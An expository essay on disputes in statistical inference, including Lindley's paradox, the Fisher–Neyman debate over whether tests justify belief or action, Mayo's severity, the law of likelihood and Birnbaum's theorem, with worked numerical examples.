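A simple version uses n observations from a normal population with variance 1. The hypothesis is that the population mean is zero, and it has a prior probability of one-half. The other half is spread over the non-zero values in a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let z be the sample mean divided by its standard error, 1/√n. The sample mean has variance 1/n if the hypothesis is true, and 1 + 1/n on average over the alternatives. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the posterior odds on zero:

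√(n + 1) × exp[−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)].

If z is fixed at 1.96, which is just significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test, the exponential hardly changes as n grows, but the square root keeps increasing.

| Observations | Sample mean when z is 1.96 | Posterior probability of zero | z that leaves the odds even | Size of a test with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
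| 100 | 0.196 | 0.60 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.82 | 2.6 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.94 | 3.0 | 0.002 |

With 42 or more observations, a result that is only just significant makes a true mean of zero more probable than it was before. A sample mean of 0.0196 would be rather unusual if the true mean were zero, but much more unusual if the true mean were drawn from a distribution that puts most of its probability on values many times larger.

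Lindley concluded that the same significance level represents different degrees of conviction in small and large samples. He thought people had used significance levels successfully because the posterior probability changes slowly, so the two approaches roughly agree in samples of moderate size.

### What the paradox depends on

The posterior probabilities depend heavily on how widely the Bayesian spreads the alternatives. Lindley spread them evenly over an interval of unit length and got 0.16 for 10 observations, 0.37 for 100 and 0.85 for 10,000. If the normal curve in the table had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the posterior probability of zero after 100 observations would be 0.94 instead of 0.60. Jeffreys had found an extreme case in 1935. If the possible differences between two measurements have no limit, no number of observations can establish that a difference exists. He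 took the limit from the range of the observations, so his prior depended partly on the data.

This is a serious weakness in the Bayesian test, because an investigator with only a vague idea of the alternatives will tend to spread them widely and so unintentionally favour the hypothesis that the mean is zero. But it does not justify the usual reading of the 5 per cent level. When z is 1.96, the best-fitting value of the mean has 6.8 times the likelihood of zero, however many observations there are. A Bayesian who starts at even odds therefore cannot reduce the probability that the mean is zero below 0.13, even by choosing the alternatives after seeing the data.

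The other contested assumption is that the mean could be exactly zero. Berger and Sellke (1987) note that the paradox relies on large samples and, to some extent, on this assumption. Lindley thought the assumption clearly correct in some cases. For example, two genes on different chromosomes are not linked, so a geneticist testing for linkage has good reason to give "no linkage" a large prior probability. Lindley also considered telepathy experiments in which a guesser without special powers succeeds one time in five. Someone who started with an open mind would have no reason to change their odds after a run of 48 guesses that was just significant at 5 per cent.

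He wrote that 1,600 such guesses would raise the probability of no telepathy to 95 per cent, but his table gives 85 per cent for that number, and 95 per cent requires about 16,000. For one subject, a Mrs Stewart, who had 9,410 successes in 37,100 trials, the same method puts the probability that chance alone was at work below 10⁻¹³⁰. This does not establish telepathy, since errors in the records or cheating would also raise the success rate above one in five.

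In most research an effect of exactly zero is hard to believe, and the hypothesis is shorthand for an effect too small to matter. Jeffreys answered that if the plausible small effects are well below the standard error, the data cannot distinguish them, and the calculation for exactly zero applies to all of them together. With 10,000 observations the standard error is 0.01, so this answer begins to fail for effects of about that size.

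The conflict looks less severe if the Bayesian replaces the hypothesis that the mean is exactly zero with a narrow normal curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 10,000 observations with a mean of 0.0196, this hypothesis of a very small mean has a posterior probability of 0.97. The test rejects a mean of exactly zero, the Bayesian concludes that the mean is close to zero, and both can be right. A 95 per cent confidence interval reported alongside the test would also show this, since it runs from 0 to about 0.04. Problems arise when someone takes "significant" to mean that the effect is large or that the hypothesis was badly wrong.

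### Keeping the size fixed

Fixing the size of a test can lead an investigator to reject a hypothesis that the evidence strongly favours, even when there are only two simple hypotheses. Suppose that the investigator compares p = 0.5 with p = 0.8 in 100 trials instead of ten, and again wants a size of about 5 per cent. The best critical region starts at 59 successes and has a size of 0.044. An investigator who observes 59 successes therefore rejects p = 0.5 in favour of p = 0.8, although that result is about 19,000 times more probable if p is 0.5.

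A Bayesian who assigns even prior odds and considers the two errors equally serious would set the limit at 67 successes. Raising the limit from 59 to 67 cuts wrong rejections from 4.4 per cent to 0.04 per cent and increases wrong acceptances from almost none to 0.07 per cent. Hardly anyone who looked at both error rates would prefer the limit of 59.

Neyman and Pearson left the choice of significance level to the investigator, and as Lindley acknowledged, their theory does not justify keeping that level fixed as samples grow. He also recalled that Pearson, in the discussion of an earlier paper of Lindley's, had calculated how the level would have to change with the sample size if the priors and costs stayed the same. An investigator who lets both error rates fall as the data accumulate will usually agree with the Bayesian in large samples. But Neyman and Pearson's theory has no rule for how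 quickly the significance level should fall, which the Bayesian gets from the priors and costs.

Lindley also raised an objection that choosing a better size does not answer. Neyman and Pearson's theory explains why an investigator should reject hypotheses when the sample falls in the tail. But an investigator who has seen the sample knows exactly where in the tail it fell, and Lindley thought the investigator should then compare the likelihoods at that point. In the 100 trials, 59 successes and 90 successes both fall in the region of size 0.044, but 59 successes favour p = 0.5 over p = 0.8 by about 19,000 to 1, while 90 successes favour p = 0.8 by an enormous margin.

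Statisticians still disagree about what the paradox implies. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, reviews several proposed resolutions and focuses on a critical account that Aris Spanos published the same year.

In the preface to the first edition of his textbook, reprinted in Jeffreys (1948), *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys found very good agreement on the whole between his results and statistical practice. But he complained that statisticians who refused to speak of the probability of a hypothesis had no way to state the question they were asking. In the preface to the second edition, he added that he still could not tell whether these statisticians meant a rejection as a claim about the hypothesis. As far as he could judge, they had given themselves no reason to stop using a rejected hypothesis to make predictions.

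## Whether a test result justifies a belief or only an action

Jeffreys could not tell what statisticians meant by rejecting a hypothesis, partly because they disagreed about it. Fisher thought a significant result could justify a scientist in changing an opinion. Neyman thought it could justify only a decision to act in a certain way. They argued about this in 1955 and 1956 in the Royal Statistical Society's journal. Fisher began with *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Pearson and Neyman each replied, and Fisher restated his case in his 1956 book.

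In his summary, reprinted in Error Statistics' *“Statistical methods and Scientific Induction” with replies by Neyman and E.S. Pearson* (2022), Fisher complained that people had reinterpreted ordinary significance tests as "some kind of acceptance procedure" leading to decisions in Wald's sense. The mathematician Abraham Wald had extended Neyman and Pearson's theory to any choice between actions, with a loss assigned to each mistake.

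### Fisher's objections

In acceptance sampling, a form of quality control, a factory might test 100 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000, then ship or scrap the whole batch depending on the result. The manager knows which bulbs belong to the batch, repeats the procedure on every batch, and can estimate what each kind of mistake costs. *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?* (Rubin, 2020) quotes Fisher as saying that he had no contempt for such procedures and was thankful for them whenever he travelled by air. But he considered scientific discovery so different that the analogy was "not helpful". Scientists cannot foresee what other people will do with a published result, so he saw no way to quantify the consequences of being wrong.

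Fisher also suggested that the confusion came easily to Russians, who learned that pure science should serve a five-year plan, and to Americans, who might mistake drawing correct conclusions for "speeding production, or saving money". Neyman replied that the idea of a loss from faulty judgments went back to Laplace and Gauss. Gauss compared estimation to a game of chance in which the player can only lose, and took the loss to be the square of the error, admitting that this was partly arbitrary. Neyman was right about the history, but Gauss's loss is a convention for comparing estimates, and it does not show that anyone can measure the harm done by a mistaken scientific conclusion.

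Fisher next objected that a decision is final, whereas the opinion a scientist forms from a test may change after the next experiment. This is unfair to Wald, whose theory covers whole sequences of experiments and lets the investigator choose at each stage whether to stop or continue. Neyman compared Fisher's work on experimental design to tactics and Wald's to strategy. Still, a scientist who expects to revise an opinion needs to know how strong the evidence for it was. The rule of eight rejects p = 0.5 after either eight or ten successes, although ten are much stronger evidence, so a report of the rejection alone is a poor starting point for the next experiment.

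Fisher also objected to the phrase "repeated sampling from the same population". The size of a test is a frequency in such repeated samples. The phrase has a clear meaning in a factory, where the samples come from an actual batch, but a scientist's population is hypothetical, and Fisher noted that "it could be defined in many ways". Rubin gives the example of a study of self-esteem in men and women that uses first-year psychology students at one university. The population might be those students, all psychology students or young people in general, and nobody knows in advance which features of the study affect the result. Rubin concludes that Neyman and Pearson's tests suit only people who are sure which repetitions would be equivalent to the original study.

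That requirement is too strict. An investigator can say that a rule will reject a true hypothesis 5 per cent of the time if the model is correct, without being certain that the model is correct. Fisher's own significance levels are also frequencies in imaginary samples. When he calculated a probability of 1 in 2,150 for the convicted twins, nobody was going to repeat the sampling 2,150 times. He said that the relevant population consisted of samples "in all relevant respects like that observed", which leaves the scientist to guess what is relevant, just as Neyman and Pearson's investigator must.

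Zabell (1992) shows that Fisher himself had relied on repeated sampling in his early fiducial argument. This makes it hard to accept his suggestion that the idea came from people who lacked contact with the natural sciences, though his later objection to it could still be right.

### When a test fails to reject

Fisher said that the phrase "errors of the second kind" indicated "mental confusion", because the tested hypothesis alone is not enough to calculate how often such errors occur. Neyman agreed that it is not enough. The rate of these errors for the rule of eight depends on the true value of p, so there is no single figure until the investigator names an alternative. Neyman saw this as a reason to name the alternatives, and he thought that scientists usually have some in mind when they design an experiment.

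Fisher added that it was a well-known fallacy to think a test establishes a hypothesis by failing to reject it. Neyman answered with an example from Fisher's own work on factorial experiments, which test several treatments together. Two fertilisers interact if the effect of one depends on the amount of the other. In 1930 Fisher and John Wishart found no significant interaction between nitrogen and phosphate in a field trial and wrote that "it therefore becomes clear how we are to present the results". They then treated each fertiliser as having a single average effect.

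Fisher's colleague Frank Yates recommended the same procedure, although he also wrote that interactions were seldom negligible. In 1935 Neyman had shown that with only three replications a trial could easily miss interactions large enough to make the average effects misleading. These mistakes could happen far more often than the significance level suggested. Neyman was pleased that the 1937 edition of Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* considered trials with six replications.

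This was Neyman's best argument in the exchange. An agricultural scientist who wants to know whether the fertilisers interact still needs to know whether the trial was large enough to detect an interaction, even if the scientist has no interest in costs or factories.

### Neyman's act of will

Neyman had introduced the term "inductive behaviour" in 1937 to help explain confidence intervals. He defended it at length twenty years later. Neyman (1957), in *“Inductive Behavior” as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, argued that the last phase of any research consists of three mental processes:

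1. Scientists think of hypotheses that might explain the phenomena.
2. They deduce what each hypothesis implies and compare this with the data.
3. They decide to act in a particular way, which may just mean adopting a certain attitude to the hypotheses.

The first process is imagination and the second is deduction. Neyman called the third "an act of will" and said that none of the three was inductive reasoning.

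Neyman tested this account on examples from Fisher's textbook. In one, Fisher used data on the coat colours of mice to test the hypothesis that the colours occur in the same proportions in four kinds of mating. He found that P, the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, was just under 0.01, and wrote that the departures from the hypothesis "are not fortuitous". Neyman pointed out that this does not follow, since a P below 0.01 occurs about once in a hundred experiments when the hypothesis is true. He thought Fisher had taken a "calculated risk". Fisher would presumably plan further experiments assuming that some types of mice survive better than others, and if they do not, "there would result some unpleasantness".

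Neyman was right that Fisher's conclusion was not a deduction, but Fisher never said it was. He had defined inductive reasoning as reasoning whose conclusions are uncertain. Calling the last step an act of will also doesn't explain why some such acts are sensible. Someone who draws the same conclusion when P is 0.5 performs an act of will too, and Neyman would have criticised it. He could do so by showing that such a rule leads to too many errors, which is a reason for preferring one conclusion to another.

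The textbook examples also show that Fisher did not always follow his own advice. In 1956 he called it "absurdly academic" to suppose that scientists reject hypotheses at a fixed significance level "from year to year, and in all circumstances". But in the passage on mice he said that if the deviation was clearly significant, it made no practical difference whether P was 0.01 or 0.000001. Neyman objected to this "automatic" rule. He wanted the level to depend on how serious each error would be and on the power of the test, so he might use 0.001 in one problem and 0.05 in another.

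Neyman objected more broadly to the idea that a formula can determine how strongly everyone should believe a hypothesis. He attributed this idea to both Jeffreys, who used Bayes' theorem, and Fisher, who used P values and likelihood. Neyman wrote that beliefs are "a very personal matter" and that actions also depend on what people want. His example was a traveller who is firmly convinced that a flight will not end in an accident but still buys insurance. He objected to inventing prior probabilities for other people to use, but not to using Bayes' theorem when the problem itself supplied them.

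The insurance example doesn't separate action from belief as well as Neyman thought. The traveller believes an accident is very unlikely but possible, and buys insurance because even a small chance of disaster matters. If the traveller thought a crash was ten times as likely, the policy would be worth a higher price. The decision depends on both the degree of belief and the consequences, as it does for the Bayesian who weighs prior odds against the harm of each error.

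Neyman also gave belief a role in choosing a rule. He wanted scientists to work out, for every possible state of the world, how often a rule would lead to each action. For a polio vaccine, they would ask how often the rule would lead to mass vaccination if the vaccine were dangerously toxic, and how often it would lead to abandoning the vaccine if it protected 95 per cent of children. Each scientist could then choose a rule "in accordance with his own preferences and beliefs". Neyman thought it an advantage that he imposed no beliefs on anyone, but this left him with no answer for a scientist who asked how the data should change those beliefs.

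Neyman also needed to explain why error rates matter to people who never repeat an experiment, and he did so in 1977 in a passage that Rubin quotes. He argued that researchers in astronomy, medicine and traffic engineering test different hypotheses at different significance levels, but the proportion of true hypotheses they reject will be close to the average of those levels. If they test 1,000 true hypotheses, half at the 1 per cent level and half at the 9 per cent level, they will reject about 50 of them, or 5 per cent. Neyman concluded that error rates have a meaning even if nobody samples the same population repeatedly.

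Rubin objects that such an average describes the researchers and gives no error rate for any particular test. This is a little unfair, since each test in Neyman's sequence also has its own size. But Neyman's argument does treat a set of tests as satisfactory if their average error rate is satisfactory, however the errors are distributed among them.

### Right 95 per cent of the time

A chemist wants to weigh a specimen and has two instruments. Both have normally distributed errors centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 grams for the precise instrument and 10 grams for the coarse one. A coin toss decides which instrument the chemist uses, and the chemist knows the outcome. The table compares two rules for reporting the weight as the reading plus or minus a margin.

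| | Precise instrument | Coarse instrument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule: margin in grams | 0.2 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| First rule: range contains the true weight | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Second rule: margin in grams | 0.5 | 16.4 | 8.5 |
| Second rule: range contains the true weight | Almost 100% | 90% | 95% |

Both rules are right 95 per cent of the time overall, but the second has the smaller average margin. It allows almost all of its errors to occur with the coarse instrument, where allowing a few more errors narrows the margin by several grams. Someone who cares only about the overall error rate and the average margin should prefer the second rule.

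Suppose the coin has selected the coarse instrument and the chemist has used the second rule. The figure of 95 per cent is correct for the whole procedure, but the relevant figure for what to believe about this specimen is 90 per cent. The figure for the whole procedure is higher only because it includes weighings on an instrument that the chemist did not use. A chemist who offered bets at 95 per cent after every weighing would steadily lose money to someone who bet against the range only when the coin had selected the coarse instrument.

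David Cox published a version of this example in 1958, about a test instead of a range. Suppose the hypothesis is that the weight is zero and the alternative is that it is 10 grams. A test that wrongly rejects the hypothesis 5 per cent of the time with each instrument has an average power of 0.63. A test that wrongly rejects it 10 per cent of the time with the coarse instrument and almost never with the precise one also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the time overall, but has an average power of 0.69. The Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore favours the second kind of test. Cox thought this acceptable for finding a rule with good long-run properties, but not for learning from the data in hand.

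Fisher's idea of a recognisable subset explains what is wrong with the 95 per cent figure. Weighings on the coarse instrument form a subset with a different frequency, and the chemist can recognise that this weighing belongs to it. The example makes Fisher's complaint about "the same population" precise, because the chemist has to decide whether the relevant repetitions include both instruments or only one.

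Statisticians who rely on error rates can answer by conditioning, which means calculating the rates only from repetitions that share some known feature of the actual case. The outcome of the coin toss is an ancillary statistic, like the distance between the two crossings in Fisher's example of the random lines. A chemist who conditions on the toss after using the coarse instrument will report that the second rule is right 90 per cent of the time, or switch to the first rule, which is right 95 per cent of the time with either instrument.

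Neyman's theory allows the chemist to choose the first rule. But the aim of making as few errors as possible on average does not lead to that choice, and his 1977 argument gives no reason to prefer either rule. The reason for conditioning is that the chemist wants to know what this reading shows about this specimen.

It is also hard to say where conditioning should stop. Every sample is unique in some respect, and a chemist who conditioned on everything would have only one case left and no frequency to report. Conditioning only on ancillary statistics avoids this, but some problems have several of them, which lead to different answers. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that the principle of conditioning ultimately leaves only the likelihood as the measure of evidence.

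Even the 90 per cent is a frequency, and Neyman denied that it becomes the probability that a particular range contains the true weight once the chemist has taken the reading. He compared this to tossing a fair coin twice. The number of heads equals one with probability one-half, but after two heads nobody would say that two equals one with probability one-half. The comparison is not quite fair, since anyone can see that two does not equal one, while the chemist cannot see whether the range contains the true weight. If the chemist knows nothing else about the specimen, 90 per cent seems a reasonable degree of confidence, but Neyman was right that this judgment about how to use a frequency does not follow from the mathematics.

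### Pearson's own view

Fisher attacked Neyman, but Pearson replied as well. Pearson said that much of the criticism rested on a remark by the statistician George Barnard that Neyman had reinterpreted Fisher's tests as an acceptance procedure. Pearson called this "historically incorrect" and said that "the original heresy" was his own. He meant the idea that a test should take alternative hypotheses into account, which he had begun to think about before he worked with Neyman.

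In the rest of his explanation, which Mayo quotes, Pearson said he had been looking for a way to express mathematically what a scientist needs when applying tests to data. He and Neyman noticed the parallel with acceptance sampling only after they had worked out the main lines of the theory. He conceded that they might have said more in 1928 about how the mathematics relates to "the scientific worker's attitude of mind". But he insisted that they had never meant that statistical analysis alone could finally settle a scientific hypothesis. He said they had always shared Fisher's view of a test as "a means of learning".

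The 1928 papers support Pearson's account, since they say that a test gives no final verdict. The 1933 papers are harder to reconcile with it. Pearson is a named author of the passage about rules of behaviour, and the companion paper uses mass production as an example.

Pearson's 1947 paper, which describes a test in three steps, is better evidence of his own thinking. In the second step, the investigator orders the possible results by how strongly they incline us to reject the hypothesis. This ordering is a judgment about evidence, and an investigator who cared only about error rates would not need it as a separate step.

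In the same paper Pearson asked why people use these rules on a single set of data when nobody will ever repeat the investigation. One possible reason was that using the rules in many investigations keeps the long-run frequency of errors low. The other was that imagining repetitions "helps to that clarity of view needed for sound judgement". He said he did not care to be dogmatic about which was right. Neyman's theory needs only the first reason. The second treats error rates as an aid to thinking about the case in hand, much as Pearson had done when explaining Fisher's sum of three probabilities to his students.

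In 1992 Mayo concluded from these passages that Pearson rejected two central features of what people call the Neyman–Pearson philosophy: justifying tests only by their long-run error rates, and using them as routine rules for making decisions. The evidence that he rejected routine use is strong. His refusal in 1947 to choose between his two reasons suggests that he found long-run error rates an incomplete justification rather than a mistaken one.

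The contrast with Neyman can also be exaggerated, since he too used power to judge what a failure to reject a hypothesis shows. In a comment on Error Statistics' *Statistical methods and Scientific Induction* (2018), Mayo admits missing this use for decades.

### Two readings of "reject"

The American statistician Birnbaum gave the clearest account of the ambiguity in 1977. On what he called the behavioural reading, rejecting a hypothesis means deciding on an action, such as scrapping a batch of bulbs. On the evidential reading, it means that the data are strong or weak evidence for one hypothesis against another. He thought that scientists who used Neyman and Pearson's methods generally had the evidential reading in mind, although it had never been stated in the theory.

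Pearson saw a draft of Birnbaum's paper in 1974 and largely agreed with it. In a note that Mayo quotes, he wrote that Birnbaum would find "signs of evidentiality" in his papers, and that he and Neyman should have clearly stated the difference between the evidential and behavioural readings. He complained that people had concentrated on the behavioural reading, often "to an absurd extent".

Birnbaum held that a concept of evidence is plausible only if data rarely qualify under it as strong evidence for an alternative when the tested hypothesis is true, and qualify much more often when the alternative is true. The rule of rejecting p = 0.5 after nine or more successes in the ten trials meets this condition fairly well. It rejects p = 0.5 in 1 per cent of samples if p is 0.5 and in 38 per cent if p is 0.8.

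Birnbaum's condition limits how often a method misleads people, but it does not guarantee that every rejection is evidence. The earlier test on two evenly spread populations also seems to satisfy the condition, with a size of 0.05 and a power of 0.35, yet it can reject the first population after an observation that both make equally probable. Someone can reasonably adopt this test as a rule of behaviour, but would be mistaken to read such a rejection as evidence for the second population.

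### Severe tests

Mayo has tried to supply the missing account of how error rates can serve as evidence in a single case. She argues that researchers have little evidence for a claim if they have done little to look for flaws in it. A claim passes a severe test when it agrees with the data and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

In Mayo's example, the hypothesis is that water from a plant has a mean temperature μ of at most 150 degrees. The average of 100 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 10, has a standard deviation of 1, and the test rejects the hypothesis if this average exceeds 152. The severity of the claim that μ is above some value m is the probability of an average lower than the observed one if μ were exactly m. The table gives this probability for an average of 152 and for a higher one.

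| Claim | Severity if the average is 152 | Severity if the average is 155 |
|---|---|---|
| μ is above 150 | 0.98 | Almost 1 |
| μ is above 151 | 0.84 | Almost 1 |
| μ is above 152 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| μ is above 153 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

On the behavioural reading, any two averages above 152 lead to the same rejection. Severity distinguishes them, which answers Lindley's complaint that the theory ignores where in the tail a sample falls. Severity also shows how much a rejection supports, since an average of 152 is good evidence that the temperature is above 150 but poor evidence that it is above 153.

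Severity also gives a reason for conditioning, because how well a test can expose an error depends on how the chemist actually did the weighing. A reading from the coarse instrument is a poor test of any claim about a fraction of a gram, however well the precise instrument would have tested it.

In the 1990s the philosopher Colin Howson pressed the serious objection that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was beforehand. He used medical tests for rare diseases, but the bag of mostly fair coins illustrates the point with smaller numbers. Suppose a coin from the bag gives eight heads in ten tosses. A fair coin would give fewer than eight heads with probability 0.945, so the claim that this coin favours heads passes with a severity of 0.945. But the claim's posterior probability is only 0.43, and anyone who bet on it at even odds would lose money on average.

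Mayo answers that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim and was never meant to be the claim's probability. Mayo also objects to applying a frequency in a population to a particular case, which she calls the fallacy of "probabilistic instantiation". The first answer is fair, but the second is much less convincing for the bag of coins, where Fisher accepted Bayes' theorem and Neyman had no objection to it. Someone who knows what is in the bag has good reason to think the coin is probably fair, even though the ten tosses are evidence against its being fair.

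Most scientific claims do not come from a bag with known contents, so the objection is usually harder to put into numbers. Severity also deals well with some cases that seem to need a prior. In the telepathy experiments Lindley discussed, the claim that Mrs Stewart guessed correctly more than one time in five passed an extremely severe test. The claim that telepathy was the cause did not, because counting correct guesses does not rule out cheating or faulty records. A sceptic can accept the first claim and doubt the second without stating a prior probability for telepathy. But if further experiments ruled out every ordinary explanation anyone could think of, the sceptic might still hesitate because telepathy conflicts with so much else people know. The severity of those experiments would not reflect that conflict.

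## Whether likelihood alone can measure support or belief

Few people after Fisher defended his claim that likelihood measures rational belief. Some philosophers and statisticians defended the weaker claim that likelihood measures how strongly data support one hypothesis over another. They treated how strongly anyone believes either hypothesis as a separate matter.

### The law of likelihood

Hacking named the principle behind this view the law of likelihood in 1965. Under this law, which Mayo sets out but rejects in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), data are evidence for one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first. On many accounts, the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. Edwards developed the law in his book *Likelihood* (1972), and the American statistician Richard Royall did so in *Statistical Evidence* (1997).

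By this law, eight successes in ten trials support p = 0.8 over p = 0.5 with a strength of 6.9. Royall gave such numbers a meaning by imagining an urn that contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black. Each time someone draws a white ball and puts it back, the likelihood ratio in favour of "only white" doubles. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall took as a benchmark for fairly strong evidence, and five give 32, his benchmark for strong evidence. The ten trials are slightly weaker evidence than three white balls.

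Royall also separated three questions: how to interpret the data as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. The coin from the bag of mostly fair coins shows how the answers can differ. Eight heads in ten tosses are evidence for a biased coin over a fair one, by 6.9 to 1, but the probability that this coin is biased is only 0.43. Whether to bet that it is biased also depends on the stakes, because the bet loses money on average at even odds but makes money at 2 to 1.

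On this view, Bowley was right to doubt that a likelihood can measure belief. But if a likelihood determines neither what to believe nor how to act, its use needs some other justification. A Bayesian can justify it by Bayes' theorem, but Edwards and Royall wanted a measure of evidence that needed no priors.

### The same results from two plans

Suppose the tenth trial was a failure and nobody recorded how the experimenter had planned the trials. The plan may have been to run exactly ten. Or it may have been to continue until the second failure, which happened to come at the tenth trial. Under the first plan, eight successes have probability

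45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)².

Under the second plan, the last trial must be a failure and the other failure can be any of the first nine, so the probability is

9 × p⁸ × (1 − p)².

The first expression is five times the second for every value of p, so the likelihood ratio between any two values of p is the same under both plans.

Tail probabilities depend on when the experimenter plans to stop. If p is 0.5, an experimenter who plans ten trials has probability 56/1024, or 0.055, of getting eight or more successes. An experimenter who continues until the second failure gets eight or more successes if the first nine trials include at most one failure, which has probability 10/512, or 0.020. At the 5 per cent level, the same ten results are significant under the second plan but not under the first.

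According to the likelihood principle, two results with proportional likelihood functions give the same evidence about the parameter. Significance tests violate this principle, and so do some Bayesian methods. Jeffreys later proposed a rule for choosing priors that takes account of how much information an experiment is expected to give. The rule gives different priors for these two plans, so the posterior mean of p is 0.77 under the first and 0.81 under the second. A Bayesian whose prior represents knowledge about p has no reason to change it when the plan changes.

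The American statistician John Pratt illustrated the principle with a story that Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) retell in *E-values as statistical evidence*. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, all of them below 10. A statistician learns that the voltmeter could not read above 10 and decides to redo the analysis. The engineer says that she had a second meter for higher readings, so the original analysis stands. The next day she discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician again wants a new analysis. She protests that she learned exactly what she would have learned if the second meter had been working.

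Her complaint is persuasive, but plans can affect error rates. Someone who tosses a fair coin, runs an ordinary 5 per cent test after every toss and stops at the first significant result is certain to reject the true hypothesis eventually. A reader who knew only the final count and applied the ordinary test would be badly misled. The dispute is over whether this stopping rule affects the strength of the evidence or only the test's error rate.

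### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two other principles that many users of error rates already found plausible. The first, the sufficiency principle, is that two results of an experiment give the same evidence if they give the same value of a sufficient statistic. The second, the conditionality principle, is that if a chance device selects one of several experiments, the result gives the same evidence as if the experimenter had chosen that experiment directly. For example, if a chemist tosses a coin to choose between a precise and a coarse instrument and gets the coarse one, the chemist can ignore the precise one when interpreting the measurement.

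Applied to the ten trials, his proof runs as follows.

1. Imagine that a fair coin decides between the two plans. By conditionality, eight successes under either plan give the same evidence with the coin toss as without it.
2. In the combined experiment, suppose that one of these two results has occurred. The chance that it came from the plan of exactly ten trials is 45/54, or five in six, whatever p is. Knowing the plan therefore gives no further information about p, and a statistic that merges the two results is sufficient.
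3. By sufficiency, the two results give the same evidence in the combined experiment. By the first step, they also do so without the coin.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. The theorem shows that such results are equally strong evidence, but it does not show that the likelihood ratio is the right measure of that strength. The square of the ratio, or its logarithm, would also satisfy the likelihood principle.

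Critics soon tried to block the proof by restricting its premises. Mayo summarises two of these attempts in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013). James Durbin (1970) reduced the data to the sufficient statistic first. The statistic no longer shows which plan the coin selected once the two results have merged, so it is impossible to condition on the coin toss. John Kalbfleisch (1975) conditioned on the actual plan first, so no combined experiment remains in which to merge the results.

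Mayo thought she could reach the same conclusion without restricting either principle. On her reading, conditionality tells investigators to use the error rates of the experiment they performed, but the second step of the proof uses the combined experiment, and she held that nobody can do both. Several statisticians replied in the journal that published her paper, under the shared title *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014). One called the theorem "logically sound" and said Mayo had confused Birnbaum's conditionality principle with a different one of Cox's. Another said she had misunderstood the sufficient statistic in the proof. A third sided with Durbin's restriction, and added that Bayesians have a better reason to accept the likelihood principle, since it follows from conditional probability.

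Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argued that Birnbaum had left out a hypothesis, that sufficiency was irrelevant, and that the theorem depended on a known flaw in conditionality that made the result "almost vacuous". Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, argued against both Evans and Mayo that the proof was correct.

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved Birnbaum's theorem for finite models and checked the proof with the computer program Lean. They also confirmed Evans's finding that the likelihood principle follows from conditionality without sufficiency, since at most four applications of conditionality connect any two results with proportional likelihoods.

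The ten trials show how strange those applications can be. Let f be the probability of eight successes under the second-failure plan, so that the plan of exactly ten trials gives them probability 5f. Imagine a device that lights a red lamp with probability f and a green lamp otherwise, and a fair coin that selects either the second-failure plan or the device. The outcomes "the trials gave eight successes" and "the device lit its green lamp" have a combined probability of

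f/2 + (1 − f)/2 = 1/2,

which does not depend on p. Whether one of these two outcomes occurred is therefore an ancillary statistic, and conditioning on it leaves an experiment with only two outcomes, whose probabilities are f and 1 − f. For the plan of exactly ten trials, let chance select the trials one time in six and the device five times in six. The combined probability is then 5/6, and conditioning leaves the same two-outcome experiment. If conditionality applies at every step, the two plans must give the same evidence.

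No scientist would normally group a set of trials with an imaginary green lamp. Kalbfleisch distinguished mathematical ancillaries like the lamp from ones that arise from how people carry out an experiment, like the chemist's coin toss. With this distinction, an investigator can accept conditioning on the toss without accepting conditioning on the lamp.

A second way to resist Birnbaum's proof is to deny that conditioning leaves the evidence equal. On this view, the chemist who reports the accuracy of the instrument used replaces a worse report with a better one. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota give an example in which a coin selects either a three-sided die or another coin, and the parameter can be 1 or 2. If the die shows 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is 2, whether or not the investigator takes the selection into account. But if the true value is 1, the method wrongly gives 2 in 58 per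 cent of repetitions of the whole procedure and in 67 per cent of repetitions with the die alone. Someone who counts error rates as part of the evidence will not accept that the two reports are equal, which Birnbaum's proof assumes.

Birnbaum came to that position by the end of the 1960s because he thought likelihood gave no adequate control over how often evidence misleads. In 1977 he made such control a condition of any plausible concept of evidence. But his verdicts on particular cases still followed the likelihood ratio of the reported decision. He called a rejection with error rates of 0.06 and 0.08 (a ratio of 15) strong evidence, and one with rates of 0.01 and 0.2 (a ratio of 80) very strong evidence.

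### How often likelihood misleads

Pearson and Neyman raised this concern in 1930, in a passage that Mayo quotes in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014). They wrote that nobody can tell small likelihood ratios from large ones without finding out "how often such values appear" when the tested hypothesis is true. For two simple hypotheses, a general limit is available without further calculation.

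Any result with a likelihood ratio of at least k against the tested hypothesis is at most 1/k times as probable under that hypothesis as under its rival. The total probability of all such results under the tested hypothesis is therefore at most 1/k times their total probability under the rival, which cannot exceed one. So if the tested hypothesis is true, the probability of getting a ratio of k or more against it is at most 1/k.

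In the ten trials, a ratio of 8 or more in favour of p = 0.8 requires nine or ten successes. If p is 0.5, the probability of this is 0.011, far below the limit of 0.125.

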